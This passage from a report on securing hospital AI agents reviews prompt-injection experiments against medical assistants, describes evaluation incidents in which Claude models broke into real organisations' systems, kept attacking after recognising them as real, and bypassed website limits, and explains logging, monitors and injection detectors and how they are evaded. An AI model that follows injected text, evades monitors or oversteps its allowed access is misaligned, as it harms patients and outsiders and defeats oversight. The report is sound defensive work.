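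MPIB is a limited guide to agents because it tests 13 open models that answer questions without tools, and it assumes that the poisoned document has already reached the model. A language model graded the responses. In 27% of cases the grader's output did not follow the required format, and the team counted those responses as unsafe, so the absolute rates may be too high. Both measures use the same scale of clinical harm, so a hospital that adopted them would still need to count unauthorised access and actions separately.

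### A medical report application, before and after a redesign

Kearns's experiment measures how much a more secure design helps a working medical application that produces a PDF report of a hospital visit. For Covid-19 cases, the application also compares the patient's X-ray with similar ones and runs Covid-Net, an image classifier that estimates the probability of the disease. The patient records were synthetic, and the X-rays came from a public research dataset.

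In the original design, a single agent had every tool. The application built the agent's prompts from copies of the data on the user's side, and a logged-in user could read and change those copies. All requests also shared one conversation, so an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report.

The redesign applied least privilege and split the work among four agents: one chooses the steps and sees no patient data, one retrieves the patient's record, one handles the X-rays, and one writes the report. The server now builds the prompts, and each agent starts a new conversation for every call. A policy file lists the tools each agent may use, and software blocks calls to any others. The redesign also screens incoming requests for signs of injection and checks the agents' responses.

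Kearns tested both designs with five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano). Each model wrote 40 ordinary reports and 40 Covid-19 reports under each design, 800 in total. Kearns also wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes: poisoning the knowledge base, injecting text into record fields, and tampering with the data a user's computer sends. Each attack ran once per model on each design, except the tampering attacks, which ran only on the original design because the redesign had removed that route. This gave 500 attack runs in total.

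Knowledge-base poisoning succeeded 31% of the time against the original design and 10% against the redesign. For injected record fields, the rate fell from 42% to 25%. Tampering with the user's data had worked 59% of the time, and the redesign removed that route altogether. The results look quite different when sorted by what the attacker wanted:

| Goal and route | Attacks on each design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
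|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a record field | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through the knowledge base | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make an agent misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

The last three goals lie outside the application's task of reporting on a patient. After the redesign, the success rate of attacks pursuing these goals fell from 21.7% to 2.5%, and no attack disclosed a patient record. But attempts to change the diagnosis through a record field succeeded 22 times out of 30, compared with 23 before the redesign. Two attacks written as a physician's note worked on every model under both designs.

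Kearns's explanation is convincing. Least privilege works by withholding the records and tools an attacker needs. An attacker who wants to change a diagnosis needs no extra access, because the agent that writes the report must already read the record and state a diagnosis. The referral agent has the same weakness because its job is to judge urgency from a letter, and no permission setting would stop the letter from misdescribing the patient's chest pain.

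Kearns proposes that ordinary software should copy Covid-Net's result into the finished report, so that the language model can't alter it, and flag any text that contradicts the result. Nobody has tested this yet. This method would be hard to use for referrals, where the letter is often the only evidence of the symptom.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Because the same attacks ran on both designs, Kearns could compare the results in pairs. If an attack beat both designs or neither, the pair gives no reason to prefer one of them. McNemar's exact test therefore uses only the pairs that differ. For record fields, 21 attacks succeeded only on the original design and four only on the redesign. If the designs were equally secure, each of those 25 pairs would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is:

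p = 2 × [C(25,0) + C(25,1) + C(25,2) + C(25,3) + C(25,4)] / 2²⁵ ≈ 0.0009

Here C(25,i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of 25. For knowledge-base poisoning the split was 22 to 1, which gives p < 0.0001.

This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but each attack appears five times, once for each model. Kearns therefore repeated the comparison, scoring each attack once by the number of models it worked on. After the redesign, ten of the 20 record-field attacks worked on fewer models, two worked on more and eight worked on the same number (p = 0.039). The improvement was clearer for knowledge-base poisoning (p = 0.002). The overall improvement is probably real, though the evidence for record fields is weaker than it appeared in the first test.

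The results are not enough to rank the models. Against the redesign, knowledge-base poisoning succeeded in one of 20 attacks (5%) on Gemini 2.5 Flash and three of 20 (15%) on GPT-4.1-nano. In the original design, every model was vulnerable to all three routes. Kearns chose five small, cheap models to reflect a realistic budget, and larger ones might do better.

The results cannot show which controls caused the improvement. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had succeeded before. In six of these, the model still attempted the forbidden call and the tool policy blocked it. The input detector stopped at most six more. The other 31 could be due to the split between agents, the prompts built on the server, the response check or simple variation between runs. A hospital that bought only the detector should expect much less than the full improvement.

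Kearns also wrote, ran and scored all the attacks alone, knowing which design was being tested, and sorted them by goal after seeing the results. None of the attacks were adapted to the finished defences. The original design was weak, so a hospital with a better one should probably expect a smaller gain. With the redesign, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, but reports took a median of 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and type of report.

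### Attacks on simulated medical agents

Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of agents, including some with larger models. Their platform covers 14 fields of work, and in the medical part, agents diagnose patients, plan treatments, and prepare bills and insurance documents. The attacks try to make an agent do one of eight things, such as change a diagnosis, prescribe a drug to which the patient is allergic, order an expensive test, inflate a bill, or collect unnecessary personal data. Direct attacks come from the user, and indirect attacks come from text, such as a tool's description or retrieved content, that the agent reads while serving an honest user.

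The team also measured how many ordinary medical tasks each agent completed without an attack:

| Agent software and model | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 91.0% | 19.1% | 30.4% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0% | 65.9% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 37.5% | 60.4% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.9% | 49.1% | 62.7% |
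| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4% | 51.7% | 75.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 57.8% | 16.6% | 54.7% |

The first two agents did their work equally well, but indirect attacks succeeded more than three times as often against the second. A hospital that compared them only on ordinary tasks would not see this difference.

Attacks worked best when the requested action looked medically reasonable. Indirect attacks made GPT-5.4 order an expensive test 84.6% of the time and prescribe an expensive drug 86.2% of the time, but never made it order an absurd number of tests. In one example, the attacker added a false hospital policy to the description of a tool for ordering tests. A simple examination had already shown internal haemorrhoids, but the agent ordered a colonoscopy and a pelvic MRI scan. It still diagnosed the haemorrhoids correctly, so checking its diagnosis would not have revealed the attack.

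When the user plainly told the agents to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic, they did so about 47% of the time on average, but plain requests for unnecessary personal data never worked. The team suggests that safety training covers privacy better than allergy checks, which seems likely. Still, more elaborate attacks obtained personal data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93.3% of direct attempts. The rates for individual goals appear to be based on about 30 attempts each, so small differences between them mean little.

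The rates are probably too high for a typical hostile letter and too low for a determined attacker. Chen and colleagues kept attacks that had already beaten an agent running GPT-5.1, then replayed them unchanged on the other agents. An attacker who adapted them to the hospital's own agent might do better. Someone who can only send a fax might do worse, because text in ordinary content was less effective than text in a tool's description. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates across all 14 fields were 26.7% for ordinary content and 63.4% for tool descriptions. The platform dates from May 2026, so the results do not cover GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.

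Building the platform took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in model fees, so few hospitals could build something similar. But the platform is open source, so a hospital or its supplier could adapt the medical environment and spend its effort on its own tools and rules.

### What a test of models leaves out

Many medical stress tests give a model a written scenario and grade its answer. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested eleven models this way in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, using 690 scenarios written by three clinicians. The scenarios cover clinical errors, bias, privacy, ethics and other subjects. Some contain deliberate difficulties, such as missing context or conflicting details.

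Average scores ranged from 0.791 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for a model called X-BAI, out of 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-5 averaged 0.979 and never scored below 0.53. Feier and colleagues argue that the worst result matters more than the average, because one missed emergency can outweigh many good answers. This principle is sound for security tests too. But a model's lowest score is very unstable when it answers each scenario only once, and a second run might give a different model the zero.

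GPT-5 graded the answers first, although it was also one of the models being tested. Clinicians then reviewed about 760 answers, a tenth of the total, and found that GPT-5 had given too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step, for example in cases of chest pain or suicidal thoughts. A hospital that uses a model to grade its own stress test should expect the same problem and have clinicians check the dangerous cases. The researchers all work at John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company with a commercial interest in the subject.

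The models in this study only wrote text, so the results are limited evidence of how agents would behave. A model that can explain why it should not open a stranger's chart might still open one, and no scenario tested this by giving a model access to charts. A hospital could use the results to reject a poor model before building an agent, but it would still have to test the agent.

### Testing without harming patients or outsiders

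A stress test tries to make an agent do harmful things, so the test can cause harm. If the copy of the referral agent is still connected to the real messaging system, a successful attack could send a frightening message to a real patient. If the copy can reach the real calendar, it could take an appointment slot that someone needs. Using synthetic patients is not enough to prevent this, because an invented phone number or email address may belong to a real person.

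Security tests of AI agents can accidentally reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude was told to find a secret on a fictional network and that it had no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

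In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. At some point in each run it identified the system as real, but it continued the attack. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A newer research model also broke into a real company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as unrelated to the test. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

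Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to faulty test setups. It says checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped, and that Claude would probably have stayed offline if its instructions had specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some AI training.

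Anthropic later added a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A further review found that models had exploited other faults in its test environments, though none led to a break-in outside those environments.

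The problem also occurred outside tests of hacking. In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on the sites. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Another incident that began in an evaluation involved Medicare, which shows that healthcare bodies can be among the outsiders affected.

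A test of the referral agent is more like these ordinary tasks than a hacking exercise. The agent might fill in a real practice's contact form because a letter lacks a date of birth, without anyone intending harm. Telling it that it is in a test, or that it has no internet access, would not prevent this. The hospital needs to block outgoing connections in the network itself and then try every route out, including suppliers' routes. Messages, faxes and calls should go to a simulated recipient that records them. Someone with the authority and means to stop the test should watch it as it runs.

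Isolation makes the test less realistic, because a simulated fax service may not fail in the same ways as the real one. If the hospital wants to include a supplier's live service, it should first get the supplier's agreement on what the testers may attack and when. The hospital should also protect the test environment as carefully as its other systems, since it holds a working copy of the agent, its tool settings and a collection of attacks known to succeed.

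## Which signals are worth watching?

Once an agent is live, its operators can't test it on invented patients or reset the EHR after a mistake, so they depend on signals. These are recorded events or trends that may show an attack or an agent acting outside its authority, though a signal is rarely proof of either. If the referral agent opens the wrong chart, the log looks much the same whether an attacker caused the error or the family doctor mistyped a date of birth.

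### Where to find the signals

The table lists the invented hospital's signals by where the evidence appears. The innocent causes it gives are judgements, not counts from a real hospital.

| Signal | What it may mean | Commonest innocent cause | Log that holds it | Who should look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inputs:* text that reads like an instruction to software | Prompt injection | A normal request, such as "please book within two weeks" | Input screening log | IT security |
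| *Inputs:* unknown sender | Forged referral | A new practice or fax number | Fax server log | Referral clerks |
| *Record access:* chart of a patient the letter is not about | Injection, or an agent overstepping | Wrong date of birth, or relatives with the same name | EHR audit log | Privacy office |
| *Record access:* unusual number of charts, or unusual hour | Stolen credentials | A backlog after a holiday | EHR audit log | Privacy office |
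| *Tool calls:* refused call | Injection, or an agent working around a restriction | An update that needs a permission nobody granted | Tool policy log | IT security |
| *Tool calls:* new tool or odd sequence | Compromised supplier | A new product feature | Agent log | IT security and the supplier |
| *Outgoing traffic:* blocked destination | Attempt to send data out | A supplier's new address | Firewall log | IT security |
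| *Outgoing traffic:* another patient's details, or a link, in a message | Disclosure | A carer's name, or a link to a clinic map | Messaging log | Privacy office |
| *Configuration:* changed model, permission or tool description | Tampering | An update that nobody announced | Change log | IT department |
| *Configuration:* password or access key in a readable file | An opening for theft | A developer's shortcut | Configuration scan | IT security |
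| *Resource use:* jump in cost or queue length | Junk faxes, or an endless loop | Seasonal demand | Server and billing logs | IT operations |
| *People:* corrections and complaints | Altered care or disclosure | An ordinary model error | Incident reports | Clinical safety team |
| *People:* approvals within seconds | Reviewers have stopped checking | Easy cases | Approval log | Department manager |

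Goh and colleagues make hospital IT security responsible for audit logs and alerts, and want it to log every blocked request and action. That works for firewalls and tool policies. But a security analyst may not be able to judge whether an agent had a good reason to open a mother's chart for a letter about her baby, so the privacy office and clinical staff also have to review some signals.

Incoming text is the earliest place to look, but screening it catches few attacks. Kearns's redesigned medical report application scored each request for its resemblance to known injection phrases. It rejected requests with high scores, and logged those with middling scores as suspicious but let them through. Of 20 attacks in record fields, it rejected two, both with blunt phrases about ignoring or overriding instructions, and marked one more as suspicious. Attacks written in the style of a physician's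 note passed. The detector rejected no legitimate requests, so its alerts would have been worth reading, but a day without alerts would have been very weak evidence that no attacks had occurred.

Links in outgoing text are worth watching because an image link can carry patient details to an attacker. When the reader's device loads the image, it requests the link's web address, and an attacker who controls that address can read any details in it. One of Kearns's attacks placed such a link in the reports of three of the five models in the original design.

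Configuration signals can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine live agents at a healthcare technology company where Maiti also worked. One agent's start-up file contained 12 access keys, and two agents' credential files were readable by any program on their machines. An update had added audit logging only two days before the scan that found these faults, so the machines would have held little evidence of earlier misuse. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's directorate of health, advises regular security tests even when an organisation has changed nothing, because the tests can reveal unauthorised changes.

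Very short reviews are harder to interpret. Staff accept drafts from Epic's billing assistant unedited at a high rate, which could mean that the drafts are good or that people have stopped reading them. The hospital could occasionally insert a draft with a known error to see whether the reviewer catches it, as long as someone removes the draft before it affects a patient.

### Why refused actions are informative

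Records of refused actions, meaning actions that the model chose but other software blocked, are useful because they can reveal an attack even when the input screen doesn't recognise its wording. For example, an injection written like a physician's note can pass the screen and still lead the model to call a forbidden tool.

In Kearns's trials, the policy log recorded a blocked call in six of the seven tool-misuse attacks that the redesign stopped. In the seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5 did not attempt the call. Seven attacks is a small sample, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 49% to 97%, and the attacks repeated a few texts on different models. Still, the six entries show that the models were following hostile text, which the finished reports might not have revealed.

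When software refuses an agent's tool call, the hospital should check the rest of that task and what the agent did next. The same letter may have contained other instructions that the policy allowed and the model followed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose email is blocked by a policy check. The agent rewords the email, tries again and gets a person's approval. A log that holds only the successful email can't show whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the policy.

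Refusals also occur in ordinary work. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run, stopped all 48 attacks in a test but also 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

If an agent has broad permissions, other systems will refuse few of its requests, however badly it behaves. The EHR, for example, would allow all of the referral agent's chart lookups. Least privilege therefore improves monitoring as well as limiting damage. But an attack that stays within the agent's task triggers no refusals, and 32 of the 35 successful attacks on Kearns's redesign were of this kind.

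Every control should log its decisions, including decisions to allow something. In Kearns's redesign, the check on the agents' responses did not, which is one reason Kearns couldn't trace most of the improvement to a particular control.

### Auditing chart access by people and by agents

Nearly all EHR systems keep an audit log of who opened, changed or printed part of a chart, when and from where, according to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*. Hospitals can use these logs to look for staff who read records without a reason.

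Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, trained a model to detect access that happens outside working hours, involves unusually large numbers of records or crosses departments. It scored 0.93 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. But the logs were synthetic, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a real hospital. Iqbal and colleagues note that tests on real audit logs are rare. *From Simulation to Healthcare* describes a similar approach, which compares the volume of requests and the types of record with a user's normal activity.

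These signals are less useful for agents. The referral agent works at three in the morning if a fax arrives then, serves every department and opens a hundred charts on an ordinary day. It is more useful to check whether each chart it opened matches a letter. Even if the daily total looked normal, this check would also expose a thief who used the agent's access key to copy a few dozen charts, because those lookups would have no matching letters.

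The agent needs its own account, because if it used a clerk's login, the EHR would record the clerk as the reader. *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* (Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina, 2026) proposes linking each chart access by an agent to a purpose, a non-human identity and a responsible person or organisation. The paper offers this as a policy recommendation and does not test it.

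Patients can also notice improper access if they can see the log. In *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System*, one patient describes finding that a healthcare worker other than their dietitian had opened their past reports. Another wanted patients to be able to see who viewed what and when. A patient may already know that no referral was under way, while an analyst would have to look it up. But many patients would probably be confused by an entry that reads only "referral agent", so entries should also give the reason for the access.

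### What one log entry must contain

An entry should let an investigator reconstruct the event without asking the agent to explain it. This is how the referral agent's log might record one chart lookup:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and task number | 02:14:19, task 4471 | Which other events belong to this one? |
| Agent identity | Referral agent, own account | Which program acted? |
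| Person or office it acted for | Referral office | Who is responsible for the task? |
| Input source | Letter 4471 and its digital fingerprint | What text could have influenced the call? |
| Tool and arguments | Chart lookup, patient B, laboratory results | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Decision and result | Allowed, 14 results returned | What happened? |
| Versions | Model, instructions, tool description, permission list | What had changed since the last test? |

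Audit logs can easily leave out the arguments an agent passes to a tool. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft since adopted by a working group of the internet standards body IETF (2026), lists minimum fields for these logs but does not name the arguments among them. The fields are the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool or resource, the requested action and the decision on it, the time, a number linking related entries, any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later withdrawal of access.

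Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this list does not require arguments such as a message's recipient. A hospital could follow the list and know that the agent sent a message at 02:14 without knowing to whom. Nian and colleagues show formally that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events the log holds.

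It is also easy to lose track of an input's source, especially when an agent has memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page with a hidden instruction, saves some of the page to memory, and takes a prohibited action when it retrieves the saved text in a later session. If the referral agent kept notes between letters, each note would need a record of the letter it came from. According to another IETF draft, audit systems also often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated the task or what the user intended.

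*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also record reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. These traces could help an investigator find the sentence that misled the agent. But because the model writes its own reasoning, a trace is weaker evidence of what happened than a record of the tool call.

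### Why the agent's own log is not enough

The software that runs an agent usually writes the agent's log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) inspected 16 agent frameworks and found none with a log that an outsider could check without trusting that software.

One common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues made one agent's software write false records in 28 runs, and its hash chain passed verification every time. The chain can reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was true or complete when it was written.

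Logs can also lose events without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted tool calls from its logs in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. It had rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections, so someone with only the log could not tell that anything was missing.

When Dai and colleagues altered records and had three people read them carefully, the reviewers' majority verdict caught 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. In separate runs, comparing records with a second record from outside the agent's software caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. All these agents wrote code, so the exact rates may not carry over to hospitals.

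The EHR, fax server and messaging system can each keep their own records, so a hospital should compare these with the agent's log and look for entries missing from either side. If a chart lookup appears only in the EHR, someone may have used a stolen key, or the agent's log may be incomplete. A lookup that appears only in the agent's log could be a failed request or a false record.

A mismatch still needs investigation. Zhao imagines an email system that shows four messages from an agent's account when the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao also warns against treating a missing approval as proof of a violation when the approval log has been lost.

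### An attack on the referral agent, entry by entry

In the attack described earlier, patient A's faxed referral contains hidden instructions to send him patient B's test results. The agent's tool calls resemble those in *PhysicianBench* (2026), a simulated EHR in which agents query charts and create referrals, appointments and patient messages.

| Time | Source of the record | Entry | What a reviewer could see |
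|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Fax server | Letter 4471 arrives from an unknown number | A weak signal, since new practices often send faxes |
| 02:14:11 | Input screen | Score below the alert level | Nothing unusual |
| 02:14:15 | Agent log and EHR | Agent matches the letter to patient A and opens his chart | Normal work |
| 02:14:19 | Agent log and EHR | Agent opens patient B's laboratory results | First clear sign: the letter is about patient A |
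| 02:14:24 | Agent log | Agent searches the referral rules | Normal work |
| 02:14:27 | Agent log and calendar | Agent books a visit for patient A | Normal work |
| 02:14:31 | Agent log and messaging system | Agent sends patient A a message five times the usual length | Second clear sign: the message contains laboratory values |

The attack first becomes clearly visible at 02:14:19, 12 seconds before the results leave the hospital. An automatic check could stop the message in that time, but a person reviewing the log the next morning could not. The check could prevent the agent from reading patient B's results only if it ran before the lookup.

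The check has to compare patient B with the patient the agent first matched to the letter. A check that only searched the letter for patient B's name would find it in the hidden instruction and approve the lookup. A mismatch may have a harmless cause, so a reviewer should look at both the text the model received and the page a person would see.

Less detailed logs would hide this sign. If the agent's log recorded only which tool it used, the lookups at 02:14:15 and 02:14:19 would look the same. Without a task number, the EHR audit log would show patient B's chart as one of many that the agent opened that day.

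The altered chest-pain letter described earlier would leave no suspicious log entry. The first sign may be a call from the family doctor asking why the patient has to wait four months. Helsedirektoratet advises health services to have clinicians report errors and deviations as part of monitoring, and for this kind of attack such a report may be the only signal. The log is still useful afterwards because it shows which letter led to the booking, so the hospital can ask the practice for the original.

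### How to keep the logs from exposing patients

A log that contains every letter, chart and message would become a second store of PHI, often open to IT staff and suppliers who have no access to the EHR. Even a short entry with no clinical notes, such as a booking at an HIV clinic, can reveal something about a patient's health.

The hospital can keep most of this information out of the everyday log. The entry for patient B's lookup needs a reference to her, the type of data and the number of results, but not the results themselves. The original letter can stay in the system that stores letters, and the log can hold the letter's location and fingerprint. If someone later changes the letter, it will no longer match the fingerprint.

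Hashing doesn't hide short pieces of information. A century contains only about 37,000 possible dates of birth, so anyone could compute the hash of each one and look for a match. Patient references should therefore be random numbers, with the table linking them to patients kept in a separate, restricted system.

Credentials need similar care. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues repeats existing advice to log an identifier or fingerprint of an access token (a digital pass that lets software into a system) instead of the token itself. Otherwise, anyone who stole the log could use the tokens in it.

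Investigators will sometimes need the full text of what the model read and wrote, including its reasoning. The hospital could keep this text in a separate store that fewer people can access, delete it sooner, and log each time someone opens it. Zhao recommends similar limits on access and retention for the second record, and recommends that it hold only the fields needed to check a rule.

Deleting everything quickly would protect privacy but could destroy evidence. Healthcare breaches take an average of 220 days to identify, so a hospital that kept its logs for 90 days would often have lost the first entries by the time it needed them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the minimal log for more than a year and the full text for a few weeks, with the option to keep the full text longer when someone raises a concern.

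The people and agents under review should not be able to change the records about them. Maiti applies this to the company's audit agent, which inspects the other agents. Its actions go into a cloud log that it can't alter or delete. If a language model helps read the logs, the hospital should also remember that the logs may contain the attacker's instructions.

### Which signals to pay for first

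Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses 512 bytes per event as an illustration. At that size, if the referral agent handles 100 letters a day and each produces ten events, its basic log would grow by about half a megabyte a day. Scanning content and checking it with a model cause most of the delay, and staff time is likely to cost more than either.

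The order below is a judgement that weighs the strength of the evidence against the cost.

| Priority | Signal | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused tool calls | Measurement, in a small trial of a medical application | Low, once a tool policy exists |
| 2 | Configuration changes and exposed credentials | Faults found in live healthcare agents, but no measured effect on attacks | Low, with scheduled scans |
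| 3 | Charts with no matching letter | Measurement of a similar comparison on coding agents, but not on charts | Moderate, because the logs need shared task numbers |
| 4 | Clinicians' corrections and patients' complaints | Expert advice and individual accounts | Moderate, mostly staff time |
| 5 | PHI and links in messages | Measurement of one attack with links, otherwise judgement | Moderate to high, because software must scan every message |
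| 6 | Instruction-like text in inputs | Measurement, with poor results | Moderate, with some delay |
| 7 | Resource use, unusual hours and very short reviews | Expert advice or judgement, plus synthetic data on staff access | Low |

The last group is easy enough to collect anyway, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it to find a careful attacker. Corrections and complaints rank above message scanning, even though the evidence for them is weaker, because they may reveal changes to patients' care that no technical log would show.

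A hospital can also change the agent to make a signal easier to monitor. If the agent used the fixed appointment message suggested earlier, software could block any message with extra content, and each blocked message would be a clear signal.

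## How do monitors tell an attack from ordinary work?

The referral agent's log may record that it opened patient B's results, but not whether an attacker caused this. Software can sort such events in four ways. It can check each action against fixed rules, score incoming text for signs of injection, compare the agent's behaviour with a statistical profile of what it usually does, or have a second model review the action. Each method misses some attacks and raises some false alarms about legitimate activity.

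### Fixed rules checked at run time

A fixed rule defines what an agent may never do, and software checks each action against it before the action takes effect. For example, a rule could bar the referral agent from opening any chart that doesn't belong to the patient it first matched to the letter. This check doesn't depend on how the letter is worded.

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, describe a monitor called C-Trace that enforces four principles of the EU's data protection law, GDPR. It records a session as a sequence of events e₁, e₂, … eₙ and labels each event with the categories of data it carries and the purposes it serves. The rule on data minimisation requires, for every tool call eᵢ:

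C(eᵢ) ⊆ N(eᵢ)

Here C(eᵢ) is the set of data categories in the call, and N(eᵢ) is the set that the policy lists as necessary for the call's purposes. A billing call that includes a patient's diagnosis breaks the rule if the policy does not list diagnoses as necessary for billing. Of the other three rules, one requires consent before any processing that depends on it, one forbids purposes that the policy does not declare, and one forbids disclosing a person's data after that person has asked for its erasure. A user's claim to have already consented does not satisfy the consent rule, because only the application's own consent record counts.

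Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, including a medical one, using 400 attack dialogues and 100 harmless ones per agent. They set up the agents to carry out requests without refusing, so the results would measure only the monitor. Without a monitor, the medical agent passed on unnecessary data in 70% of one set of attacks and 100% of another. The researchers also tested Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognises personal data in single messages. It allowed 40% and 98% of attempts to use the medical agent's data for an undeclared purpose, because that violation depends on the session's policy, not on any single message. C-Trace stopped every violation and blocked no harmless dialogue.

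That perfect score follows largely from the design, which assumes that every label is correct. In practice, another program has to identify the kinds of data in a message from free text. When the researchers randomly removed 10% of the category labels, C-Trace missed up to 12% of violations. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, it raised false alarms on up to 16% of harmless dialogues. With half the labels removed, it missed up to 48% of some types of violation by the medical agent.

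Rules are therefore most reliable when they use fields that software already stores exactly, such as a patient number, a tool name or a recipient. They are also fast. C-Trace typically added about two millionths of a second per event. But the referral agent's chart rule works only if the agent first matches the letter to the right patient. If a forged letter leads the agent to match the wrong patient, the rule will allow access to that patient's chart and block access to the right one. It will also block a legitimate lookup of a mother's chart for a letter about her baby, unless someone has written an exception.

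### Scoring incoming text

The detector in Kearns's redesigned medical report application gives each request a risk score:

risk = 0.65 × semantic score + 0.35 × anomaly score + keyword score

The application first converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The semantic score is the text's highest similarity to any of 55 known injection phrases. The anomaly score measures how far the text lies from the average of a set of harmless examples, and reaches 1 at three times their typical distance. The keyword score adds a fixed amount for each of five categories of suspicious words, up to 0.6. The total cannot exceed 1. The application rejects requests with a total of 0.70 or more. It allows those from 0.40 up to 0.70 but logs them as suspicious.

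Suppose a request has a semantic score of 0.60, an anomaly score of 0.40 and a keyword score of 0.12:

0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.39 + 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.65

The application logs this request but allows it, so the model still reads the text. Even an exact copy of a known injection phrase would get only 0.65 from the semantic part, so the other two scores would have to add to that for it to reach 0.70. An attack written like a doctor's note scores low on all three. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.45, 0.10 and 0 would give it a risk of 0.33, which is too low even to be logged.

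The detector caught very little. The two field-injection scenarios it rejected accounted for at most 6 of the 43 trials that the redesign fixed. Kearns tried splitting up the telltale words twice, and both attacks got past the detector. One of them, an instruction to report the patient as Covid-negative, worked on four of the five models under both designs. The detector also never screened retrieved text, through which ten attacks succeeded against the redesign.

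Kearns alone wrote the phrases, keywords and thresholds, and purpose-built detectors can do much better. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen such detectors on the tool outputs of simulated agents in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless outputs raised an alarm, the best detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of injections in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench.

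A detector's published score may be a poor guide to how it will perform in a hospital. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector called PIGuard caught 95% of injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% in AgentDojo, another benchmark. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data, and that it is not enough for a detector to have seen an attack's wording before.

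False alarms are easier to predict, because detectors that raised many in one agent benchmark tended to raise many in the other. At their standard settings, the detectors flagged anywhere from none to more than 90% of harmless tool outputs. PIGuard gave its highest risk score to a message that said only "Password updated", which would be a nuisance for an agent that resets patients' portal passwords. A hospital can cheaply measure a detector's false alarm rate before buying it by running it on the hospital's own harmless letters.

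Medical letters may be especially likely to trigger false alarms because they contain many legitimate instructions, such as "repeat the blood test in two weeks". *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a 5.7% false-alarm rate for a set of combined defences, and most of those false alarms came from text that contained instruction-like language. Attackers also adapt to known filters, so detection rates measured on a fixed set of attacks are best read as upper limits.

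### Why most alerts can be false

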